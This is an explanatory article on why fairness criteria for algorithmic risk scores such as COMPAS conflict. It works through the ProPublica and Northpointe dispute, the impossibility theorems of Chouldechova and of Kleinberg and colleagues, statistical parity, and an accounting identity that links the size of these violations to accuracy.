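# Conflicting fairness criteria in algorithmic risk assessment and the need for independent benchmarks

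## Risk scores, error rates and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic risk assessment uses a statistical formula to estimate how likely a person is to have a particular outcome, such as a new arrest, an unpaid loan or a disease. Judges consult these estimates when they set bail, and prison officials use them when they assign security levels. Because a high estimate can lead to someone losing their liberty, an obvious worry is that the formula treats some groups worse than others.

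Statisticians have several ways to check a risk assessment tool for bias, and a tool can pass one check while failing another. This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, denied this. Both sides used the same records from one Florida county, and their main figures agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits the dispute with starting much of the academic work on the subject.

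### How a tool produces a score and a flag

A risk assessment tool uses facts about a person to calculate a score. For COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), staff complete a survey with the defendant soon after arrest, drawing partly on administrative records. The survey has more than 130 questions, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). The scale for general reoffending draws on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and signs of juvenile delinquency. Race is not an input, but some inputs correlate with it.

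The defendant then receives three scores from 1 to 10, one each for the risk of reoffending in any way, reoffending violently and failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. These scores rank people by risk but are not probabilities. The theory is easier to follow with a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability of reoffending. About seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 should then reoffend, though the score doesn't identify which ones.

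Many decisions based on risk scores are yes-or-no, such as whether to release someone before trial. To turn a score into a yes or no, the tool flags everyone at or above a threshold as high risk. Where to put the threshold is a policy choice. A lower one catches more of the people who will reoffend but also flags more people who will not. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone, which would favor a low threshold.

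Once enough time has passed to see who reoffended, each person falls into one of four cells. Flagged people who reoffend are true positives, and flagged people who do not are false positives. Among the rest, those who reoffend are false negatives and those who do not are true negatives. ("Positive" refers to the outcome the tool looks for, which here is reoffending.) Every criterion that depends on flags concerns ratios between the numbers of people in these cells.

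Tools of this kind remain in use in 2026. Many US states and localities use COMPAS to inform bail, sentencing and parole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that judges there may consider the scores at sentencing if they come with warnings about their limits. Michigan developed a newer system for classifying prisoners with the nonprofit Recidiviz and scheduled a pilot for December 1, 2026. The pilot covers selected men's prisons where a person's classification affects movement, supervision and access to programs. Officials expect the system's predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate than the current ones, but Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state's announcement does not explain how they arrived at that figure.

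### The criteria, worked through on two groups

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. It gives each person a score of either 0.7 or 0.2 and flags everyone who gets 0.7. According to the records, 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. These are the groups' recorded base rates.

| | Flagged (score 0.7) | Not flagged (score 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, reoffend | 420 | 80 | 500 |
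| Group A, do not reoffend | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Group A, all | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Group B, reoffend | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Group B, do not reoffend | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Group B, all | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The rates that matter for the fairness criteria follow by division.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| Share flagged | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
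| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 420 of 600 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 180 of 500 = 36% | 60 of 700 = 8.6% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 80 of 500 = 16% | 160 of 300 = 53% |
| Average score of those who reoffend | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Average score of those who do not | 0.38 | 0.24 |

In the formal criteria, S is a person's score, t is the threshold, and G is the person's group. Y is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the probability that a person with score s has the outcome.

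- Calibration within groups: among people with score s, a share s has the outcome, in every group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g. The example passes, because 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend in each group, and 20% of those with a score of 0.2.
- Predictive parity: among flagged people, the share who have the outcome is the same in every group. P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, G = B). This share is the PPV, and the example passes with 70% in both groups.
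- Error-rate balance, or equalized odds: the groups have the same FPR, P(S ≥ t | Y = 0, G = g), and also the same FNR, P(S < t | Y = 1, G = g). The example fails on both.
- Class balance: people with the same actual outcome have the same average score in every group. With E for an average, E(S | Y = 1, G = A) = E(S | Y = 1, G = B), and likewise for Y = 0. The example fails here too.
- Statistical parity: the tool flags the same share of each group, P(S ≥ t | G = A) = P(S ≥ t | G = B). Another version compares the groups' average scores. The example fails by either version, with 60% flagged against 20% and average scores of 0.5 and 0.3.

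*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) introduced class balance as two conditions, one for people with the outcome and one for people without. Class balance applies the idea behind error-rate balance to scores instead of flags, so it needs no threshold. Statistical parity, unlike the other criteria, ignores who actually reoffends. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and it played little part in the dispute over COMPAS.

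PPV and FPR are easy to confuse because both depend on the 180 people in group A and the 60 in group B whom the tool flagged and who did not reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, while FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call errors as a share of those with a given prediction "use" errors, because an official who uses the tool knows the prediction but not the outcome. They call errors as a share of those with a given outcome "procedure" errors.

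The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calculates the false positive rate incorrectly, dividing false positives by everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives one minus the PPV. In the example, that calculation would give a "false positive rate" of 30% in both groups, so there would appear to be no disparity. The correct denominator is everyone without the trait. With that denominator, people in group A who will not reoffend are about four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who will not reoffend.

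Calibration and predictive parity are also different criteria, although the example satisfies both. Calibration applies to each value of the score, whereas predictive parity applies to all flagged people taken together. The two are nearly equivalent when the score has only two values, because all flagged people then have the same score. With more values, a score can be calibrated and still violate predictive parity. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool flags anyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and it flags 400 people in each of two groups. If 300 of those flagged in the first group have a score of 0.9 and the other 100 have 0.6, then 330 of them reoffend, a PPV of 82.5%. If the proportions are reversed in the second group, 270 reoffend, a PPV of 67.5%.

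A tool can also have predictive parity but be poorly calibrated. This would happen if it gave everyone it flagged a score of 0.9, but 70% of the flagged people in each group reoffended. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so Chouldechova uses a weaker definition of calibration, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group.

### The figures from Broward County

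ProPublica obtained from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, the scores of all 18,610 people whom COMPAS had assessed there in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the next steps. The reporters looked these people up in public court records through April 1, 2016, matching on name and date of birth, and a random check of 400 cases found 3.75% of matches to be wrong. They counted someone as a reoffender after a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. (An arrest record can differ from what a person actually did, so these are recorded outcomes.)

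ProPublica compared error rates for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. It counted people with medium or high scores as flagged because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies are more interested in those scores than in low ones. ProPublica's published counts give the following results.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (recorded base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
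| Flagged (medium or high score) | 2,174 of 3,696 = 59% | 854 of 2,454 = 35% |
| FPR | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| FNR | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| PPV | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) based their case on the two error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to white people far more often than to Black people. The scores for violent reoffending followed the same pattern, with a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Those scores were also much less reliable overall, as only about 20% of the people flagged for violence were arrested for a new violent crime.

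Northpointe responded with a technical report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), which used the same data to compare how often flagged defendants in each group were rearrested. On ProPublica's counts, 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants had no new arrest, so a flag was about equally reliable for both groups and, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* accuses the reporters of choosing statistics that did not account for the difference in base rates. The company argued that a group with a higher rearrest rate will have more high scores, and that an unbiased score will then produce unequal error rates.

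A separate defense of COMPAS, often conflated with Northpointe's, rests on calibration. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) compared rearrest rates within each COMPAS band. The rates for white and Black defendants were 29% and 35% in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. Adding race to a regression that included the COMPAS score did not significantly improve the prediction of rearrest. The gap was wider for violent offenses, where 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants in the high band had a new arrest. In each of these comparisons, Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants in the same band, so if the scores were off, they understated the recorded risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

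ProPublica's critics also argued that the reporters had inflated the number of false positives by counting medium as well as high scores as flags. This did raise the number, but the disparity remains when only high scores count. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that, at this higher threshold, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Flores and colleagues found a similar disparity in their own sample, with false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Chouldechova tried every possible threshold and found imbalanced error rates across the range.

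Some of ProPublica's further arguments are weaker than its main finding. In its reply to the company, ProPublica observed that COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants when 51% reoffended, but only 35% of white defendants when 39% did, and concluded that the tool had put too many Black people in the high-risk group. The two-group example has the same kind of mismatch, even though its score is perfectly calibrated. The tool flags 60% of group A, where 50% reoffend, and 20% of group B, where 30% do. The position of the threshold alone can produce such a mismatch.

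Another argument relied on a regression that held constant age, sex, prior offenses and whether the person went on to reoffend. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues objected that the regression predicts a score from an event that happened after it. This objection seems a little unfair, since the false positive rate also sorts people by what they did later. A more serious limit is that two people who match on those few characteristics can differ in other things the survey asks about, such as drug use. The regression therefore refines the error-rate comparison but does not establish that COMPAS overstated the risk of Black defendants.

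ProPublica made one outright error, concluding that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It based this on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags reoffenders than non-reoffenders. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. But a likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending from their starting level, which was higher for Black defendants. By ProPublica's own PPVs, 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants.

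Barenstein noticed that ProPublica's data also contain an error. Two years of records did not yet exist for people assessed after April 1, 2014. ProPublica dropped those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the two-year reoffending rate for the whole dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates and PPVs above are too high. The FPRs do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the FNRs hardly change. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's central figures less than the ones Northpointe relied on, though Barenstein's overall figures are not enough to determine whether the two groups' PPVs remain close.

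Northpointe and ProPublica largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which of them bear on fairness. Northpointe dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." A judge cannot know whether a defendant will reoffend, and needs to know how often people flagged as high risk go on to do so. ProPublica took the perspective of a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the dispute similarly, saying that the critics showed that COMPAS lacked balance between people with the same outcome, and the defenders showed that it was calibrated.

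ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported in December 2016 that four groups of researchers, working separately, had concluded that Northpointe could not have satisfied both fairness criteria, given the different rearrest rates. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

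## Why the criteria cannot all be met

When an outcome is more common in one group than in another, no risk score can meet all of these fairness criteria at once. The proofs use only school algebra. They depend on how the numbers in the four cells add up, not on how anyone produced the score, so they also apply to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that these definitions could not all hold at once. The proofs that followed the COMPAS dispute showed the same kind of conflict in risk scores.

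### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova derived an equation that links a group's base rate to its PPV and its two error rates. For a group of N people with base rate p, TP is the number of true positives and FP is the number of false positives.

- In this group, pN people have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them and flags the rest, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
- The other (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome. The tool flags a share FPR of them, so FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.
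- The PPV is TP/(TP + FP), and 1 − PPV is FP/(TP + FP). Dividing 1 − PPV by PPV therefore gives FP/TP.

Putting the expressions for FP and TP into that last ratio, N cancels:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, meaning the number of people who have it for each person who does not. The term (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false positives for each true positive, and 1 − FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. Both groups in the two-group example fit the equation.

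| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | Product (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 | 420/500 = 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Group B | 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 | 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 | 140/300 = 0.467 | 0.086 |

Suppose a redesigned tool had the same PPV and FNR in both groups. The last two terms would then be equal, but the odds would still be 1 in group A and 0.429 in group B, so the FPR in group A would have to be 2.3 times the FPR in group B. When base rates differ, a tool can equalize any two of PPV, FPR and FNR, but the third will differ.

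Equalizing two of the criteria can make a tool miss many more of the people who reoffend. Suppose the designers keep the PPV at 70% in both groups and want to lower group A's FPR from 36% to group B's 8.6%. By the identity, 1 − FNR in group A must then fall to 0.2. The tool would flag only 100 of the 500 people in group A who reoffend, down from 420. Chouldechova points out that the designers could instead let the PPVs differ and equalize both error rates, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases.

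Matsui Smola and Smola state the exact exception. If everyone the tool flags has the outcome, then 1 − PPV and the FPR are both zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a tool could still miss many reoffenders, for example by flagging only the 40% in each group whose reoffending was certain. The criteria are also compatible if the tool never flags anyone who has the outcome, but nobody would want such a tool.

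For COMPAS, the identity implies that the error rates must differ at any threshold where the PPVs are equal, because Black and white defendants had different rearrest rates. The identity also holds within any subgroup, so the conflict remains among people with similar records if Black and white defendants in that subgroup still have different base rates. Chouldechova found that Black defendants had higher false positive rates than white defendants with similar numbers of prior offenses, even among people charged only with misdemeanors. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

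### Calibration and class balance

Using a threshold to turn a score into a flag discards most of the score's information, but the criteria conflict even without a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score is calibrated within groups and also satisfies class balance, then either the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Their theorem covers any method of giving people scores between 0 and 1, including methods that use group membership or a random draw.

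The proof has three steps.

1. *Calibration fixes the average score.* Among people with score s, a share s has the outcome. The scores of these people therefore add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Adding over every value of s, the scores of the whole group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. In group A, 600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.2 = 500, which is an average of 0.5 for 1,000 people. In group B, 200 × 0.7 + 800 × 0.2 = 300, an average of 0.3.
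2. *The average also depends on the two classes.* Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The group's average is then px + (1 − p)y. Since calibration makes this average equal to p, px + (1 − p)y = p.
3. *Class balance makes x and y the same in both groups.* The equation must therefore hold for both base rates with a single x and a single y. In the example, group A gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so x = 1 − y. Group B gives 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3. Replacing x by 1 − y turns this into 0.3 + 0.4y = 0.3, so y = 0 and x = 1.

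Other base rates lead to the same result. Rearranging the equation in step 2 gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x), which contains the same odds as Chouldechova's identity. If the odds differ between the groups but x and y do not, then x must be 1 and y must be 0. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, an average of 1 means that everyone with the outcome has a score of exactly 1, and an average of 0 means that everyone without it has a score of exactly 0.

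The calibrated score in the two-group example does satisfy the equation in step 2, but only because x and y differ between the groups.

#### The two exceptions

Perfect prediction is possible only if the known facts about people determine who will have the outcome. No available information comes close to determining who will reoffend.

Equal base rates are a more realistic exception, but they make it possible to meet all the criteria without guaranteeing it. The two equations become one, and many pairs of x and y solve it. A score that gives everyone the base rate meets every criterion but cannot tell people apart. An informative score can still fail. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffend, and the tool has so little information about the first group that it gives everyone in it 0.5. It gives half of the second group 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and people reoffend at those rates. Both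 sets of scores are calibrated, but reoffenders' average score is 0.5 in the first group and 0.82 in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that even when base rates are equal, the most accurate score may not pass all the tests, so passing them all can require a less accurate score. Finding an informative score that passes can also be hard. If people with the same known characteristics must get the same score, deciding whether such a score exists is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

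The theorem applies beyond criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must have at least one of three flaws: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, its average estimate for carriers differs between men and women, or its average estimate for non-carriers does. A more accurate test would still have at least one of these flaws unless it could tell with certainty who is a carrier.

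#### When the criteria hold only approximately

Nobody expects real data to satisfy the criteria to the last decimal, so an obvious hope is that small violations would let a tool meet all of them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem to address this. Suppose calibration and class balance each hold to within a proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where

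f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε shrinks to zero, f(ε) does too, but slowly, so the approximate theorem is much weaker than the exact one. With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, and the theorem permits base rates that differ by 10 percentage points, with no requirement on accuracy. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, so the theorem no longer restricts the two-group example, where the base rates are only 20 points apart.

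Matsui Smola and Smola proved a tighter version. They define a score's error as its distance from the actual outcome, which is 1 minus the score for a person who has the outcome and the score itself for a person who does not. If a calibrated score's class averages differ between the groups by at most τ, its average error in each group is at most τ divided by the difference in base rates. For base rates of 50% and 30%, keeping the differences in class averages to 0.05 or less would require an average error of 0.25 or less in each group. The score in the example has an average error of 0.38 in group A and 0.34 in group B, so it would have to become considerably more accurate.

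#### A weaker condition than calibration

The proof uses very little of what calibration requires. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) replaced calibration with base rate tracking and showed that the conflict with equalised odds remains. Base rate tracking requires only that the difference between the groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. A score that is 0.1 too high for everyone would pass this test but would not be calibrated.

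If the two groups have base rates p and q, and x and y are the same in both, their average scores are px + (1 − p)y and qx + (1 − q)y. The difference between these averages is (p − q)(x − y). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal p − q, so x − y must be 1. For scores between 0 and 1, that is possible only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is again perfect prediction.

### Statistical parity against the other criteria

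Calibration conflicts with the version of statistical parity that requires equal average scores whenever groups have different base rates. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages differ too. With base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, even a perfect score would average 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B.

The version of statistical parity that compares the share of each group flagged is less strict, because it concerns only one threshold. Suppose 200 people in each group of 1,000 have a score of 0.9, and the other 800 have a score of 0.4 in group A and 0.15 in group B. If these scores are calibrated, the base rates are still 50% and 30%, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 20% of each group. The tool then satisfies statistical parity, calibration and predictive parity together, but it misses 64% of the people in group A who reoffend and 40% of those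 in group B. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would flag everyone in group A but still only 20% of group B. If statistical parity must hold at every threshold, as Matsui Smola and Smola require, no calibrated score can satisfy it when base rates differ.

Statistical parity also conflicts with class balance. With the same x and y in both groups, the difference between their average scores is (p − q)(x − y), as before. Statistical parity requires this difference to be zero. If p and q differ, x must equal y, so people who have the outcome score no higher on average than people who do not. Kleinberg and colleagues state this conflict without mentioning the exception for uninformative scores. For example, giving everyone in both groups a score of 0.4 would satisfy both criteria.

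For flags, the corresponding criterion is error-rate balance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) works through this case using the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 − FNR. In a group with base rate p, the share of people the tool flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If a second group has base rate q and the same TPR and FPR, the tool flags equal shares of both groups only when (p − q)(TPR − FPR) = 0. When the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. The tool then flags people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it, as a lottery would.

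Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants who seem likely to repay on time. Here the tool predicts a good outcome, so selection benefits the applicant. Of 6,000 experienced applicants, who have been in the workforce for a long time, 2,000 (33%) repay on time, compared with 200 (10%) of 2,000 young applicants. The table compares three ways for the bank to select applicants, with the figure for experienced applicants first.

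| | Selected among those who repay | Selected among those who do not | Selected among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than a lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal shares selected | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

Only the lottery gives equal figures in every column. If the bank predicts repayment better than chance and equalizes the error rates, it selects a larger share of experienced applicants than of young ones. If it instead selects equal shares of both groups, it selects young applicants who will not repay more than twice as often as experienced applicants who will not repay.

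Investigators auditing a tool often lack reliable records of the true outcome and so can check only statistical parity. Bargh and colleagues, at the research center of the Dutch justice ministry, show that statistical parity is equivalent to a common test of proportional representation. A tool passes that test if a group makes up the same share of the people selected as of the population from which the tool selects. If a bank has 8,000 applicants, 2,000 of them young, and selects 30% of each age group, it selects 2,400 people, 600 of them young. Young people are then 25% of both the applicants and those selected.

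The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a check of this kind when an organization uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues warn that a tool can pass the check and still have unequal error rates. Algebraically, if the base rates differ and the tool predicts better than chance, a tool that passes must have at least one unequal error rate. A useful tool with equal error rates would be expected to fail. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend looking into the base rates before interpreting the result, even if investigators can only estimate them.

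### What follows from the theorems

The theorems support Northpointe's argument that unequal error rates were a consequence of different rearrest rates, but only given predictive parity. Chouldechova's identity also applies in the other direction. If a tool has equal error rates, different base rates make its PPVs unequal, and a company selling that tool could dismiss complaints about the PPVs in the same way. The identity does not determine which quantities a designer should hold equal, or establish that the difference in error rates for COMPAS was as small as it could have been.

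Neither Chouldechova nor Kleinberg and colleagues use their results to argue for a particular criterion. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one," and Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to handle the conflicts. The algebra does not settle which criterion to choose, because that choice requires an argument about what people are owed when someone makes a decision about them.

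The theorems also apply to outcomes as recorded, which for COMPAS means arrests. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. If police catch members of one group more often, the recorded base rates could differ even if the true rates are equal. The criteria would then conflict when applied to arrests but could, in principle, all hold for actual offending.

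The proofs are also limited to outcomes that either happen or do not. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the impossibility need not hold for predictions of an amount, though it does under certain conditions.

### Longer lists of criteria

Later research has found conflicts involving other criteria. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. According to *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness*, in some realistic circumstances any algorithm that meets this requirement violates both error-rate balance and predictive parity. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* finds that, under an assumption about how a model's scores are distributed, calibration conflicts with equalizing even one error rate.

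Even a single fairness criterion can limit accuracy. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) considers groups whose outcomes are not equally predictable. If even the best possible rule makes some errors in one group, any rule with equal average error in both groups must have an overall error at least as high as the lowest achievable in that group. Equalizing error may therefore require worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict.

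Matsui Smola and Smola argue that no finite list of compatible criteria can resolve the conflict. If two groups' data differ in some way, a tool that satisfies every criterion on such a list will always violate another criterion. They call this result the Pokémon theorem because one can never catch all the criteria. Unlike the earlier theorems, it applies even when base rates are equal.

Suppose a calibrated tool gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an auditor checks whether two groups have the same average score and the same share of people at or above 0.5. The first group has 250 people at each score. The second has 350 people at 0.2, 150 at 0.4, 150 at 0.6 and 350 at 0.8. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, and therefore a base rate of 50%, and half of each group scores at or above 0.5, so the tool passes both checks. But if a court detains everyone with a score of 0.8, it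 detains 25% of the first group and 35% of the second.

The auditor could add a check at 0.8, which would expose this particular difference, but with more possible scores, another difference could pass every check. Each check is a linear equation that the differences between the two groups must satisfy, and the requirement that each group's shares add up to 100% adds one more equation. Two checks therefore give three equations, while four possible scores give four unknowns. Because there are more unknowns than equations, there is always a solution in which the groups differ. In general, m checks can miss a difference when the data can take at least m + 2 values.

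The full theorem uses the same idea in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion corresponds to a direction in that space, and so does the difference between the groups' data. A tool satisfies a criterion when the difference has no component in that criterion's direction. Finitely many criteria cannot cover every direction, so the groups' data can differ even when the tool satisfies every criterion an auditor has checked. The criterion that would reveal this difference most clearly has the same direction as the difference.

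When data can take only a few values, a finite list of comparisons can establish whether two groups have the same distribution. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so comparing the share of each group at nine of those scores would be enough. It would not establish that the groups were alike in age, criminal record or anything else behind the scores.

How troubling the theorem is depends on what one means by fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola treat a list of criteria as certifying fairness only if it rules out every difference between the groups' data. Real groups nearly always differ in some way, so some criterion is nearly always violated, but that difference might be irrelevant to the decision. They acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. Their theorem is good evidence that meeting a list of criteria does not make two groups statistically alike, but it is much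 weaker evidence that a tool which meets them treats anyone unfairly.

A list of criteria can also capture most of the difference between groups without capturing all of it. Matsui Smola and Smola tested this on the COMPAS data and two sets of income data, using the main ways people in each dataset varied as the criteria. For COMPAS, two criteria left only 10% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants undetected. Reaching the same level took 12 criteria for men and women in one income dataset and 30 for white and non-white Californians in the other. When they separately matched the groups so that every input feature had the same average, a general statistical test still detected a difference between the groups in all three datasets.

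## How large the conflict is and what can reduce it

The exact theorems show that some criterion must fail when base rates differ, but they don't show by how much. Few people would worry about a gap of one percentage point between two groups' error rates, but the gap for COMPAS was more than twenty. The size of the unavoidable gap depends mainly on how accurate the score is. Researchers have also found ways to satisfy more of the criteria together by relaxing one of them, usually with some loss of accuracy.

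### An accounting identity

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation for the combined size of the violations. It applies to any score that is globally calibrated, meaning that among all the people with score s, with the groups taken together, a share s has the outcome. Such a score can still be miscalibrated within each group. For yes-or-no outcomes, the equation is:

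**weighted class imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × group gap**

- The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and their outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. In the two-group example it is 0.18.
- The group gap is group A's share of the people who have the outcome, minus its share of the people who do not. In the example, group A makes up 500 of the 800 people who reoffend and 500 of the 1,200 who do not, so the gap is 0.625 − 0.417 = 0.2083.
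- Class imbalance is group A's average score minus group B's among people with the same outcome. Its weight is the share of the population with that outcome, times group A's share of those people, times group B's share.
- Miscalibration is the difference, at a given score, between the shares of group A and group B who have the outcome. The weights work in the same way, using the people with that score.

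The right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.2083 = 0.0375. The score in the example is calibrated within groups, so the full 0.0375 must appear as class imbalance.

| | Average score, A | Average score, B | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 0.62 | 0.433 | 0.187 | 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.0938 | 0.0175 |
| Do not reoffend | 0.38 | 0.243 | 0.137 | 0.6 × 0.417 × 0.583 = 0.1458 | 0.0200 |
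| Total | | | | | 0.0375 |

The proof uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Any quantity's covariance with group membership equals the difference between the two groups' averages multiplied by both groups' shares of the population.

1. The covariance of the outcome with group membership is (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. For a globally calibrated score, this equals the covariance of the score with group membership plus the weighted miscalibration. Miscalibration is zero here, so the score's covariance is also 0.05.
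2. Part of the score's covariance is legitimate in the sense that group A has more reoffenders and reoffenders have higher scores. Over both groups, reoffenders average 0.55 and non-reoffenders 0.30, a difference of 0.25. This part is therefore 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.
3. The remaining 0.0375 comes from differences between people with the same outcome, which is class imbalance.

A perfect score would separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders by 1 instead of 0.25, and the remainder in step 3 would be zero. For any globally calibrated score, the shortfall from 1 is proportional to the mean squared error, so it shrinks as the score becomes more accurate.

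#### Why accuracy helps and adjustments often do not

Suppose better information let the tool give everyone a calibrated score of 0.9 or 0.1. To match the base rates, it would give 0.9 to 500 people in group A and 250 in group B. The mean squared error would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, and the total from 0.0375 to 0.0188. The gap between the groups' average scores would shrink from 0.19 to 0.12 among reoffenders and from 0.14 to 0.05 among non-reoffenders.

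A change that leaves accuracy the same can only move the total from one criterion to another. For example, a different tool could also use the scores 0.7 and 0.2 but flag 70% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in each group. Over both groups together, its four cells would contain the same numbers as the original tool's, so its mean squared error would still be 0.18. Class balance would now hold, but 78% of flagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, as would 27% of unflagged people in group A and 14% in group B. The weighted miscalibration would be 0.0375, equal to the class imbalance removed.

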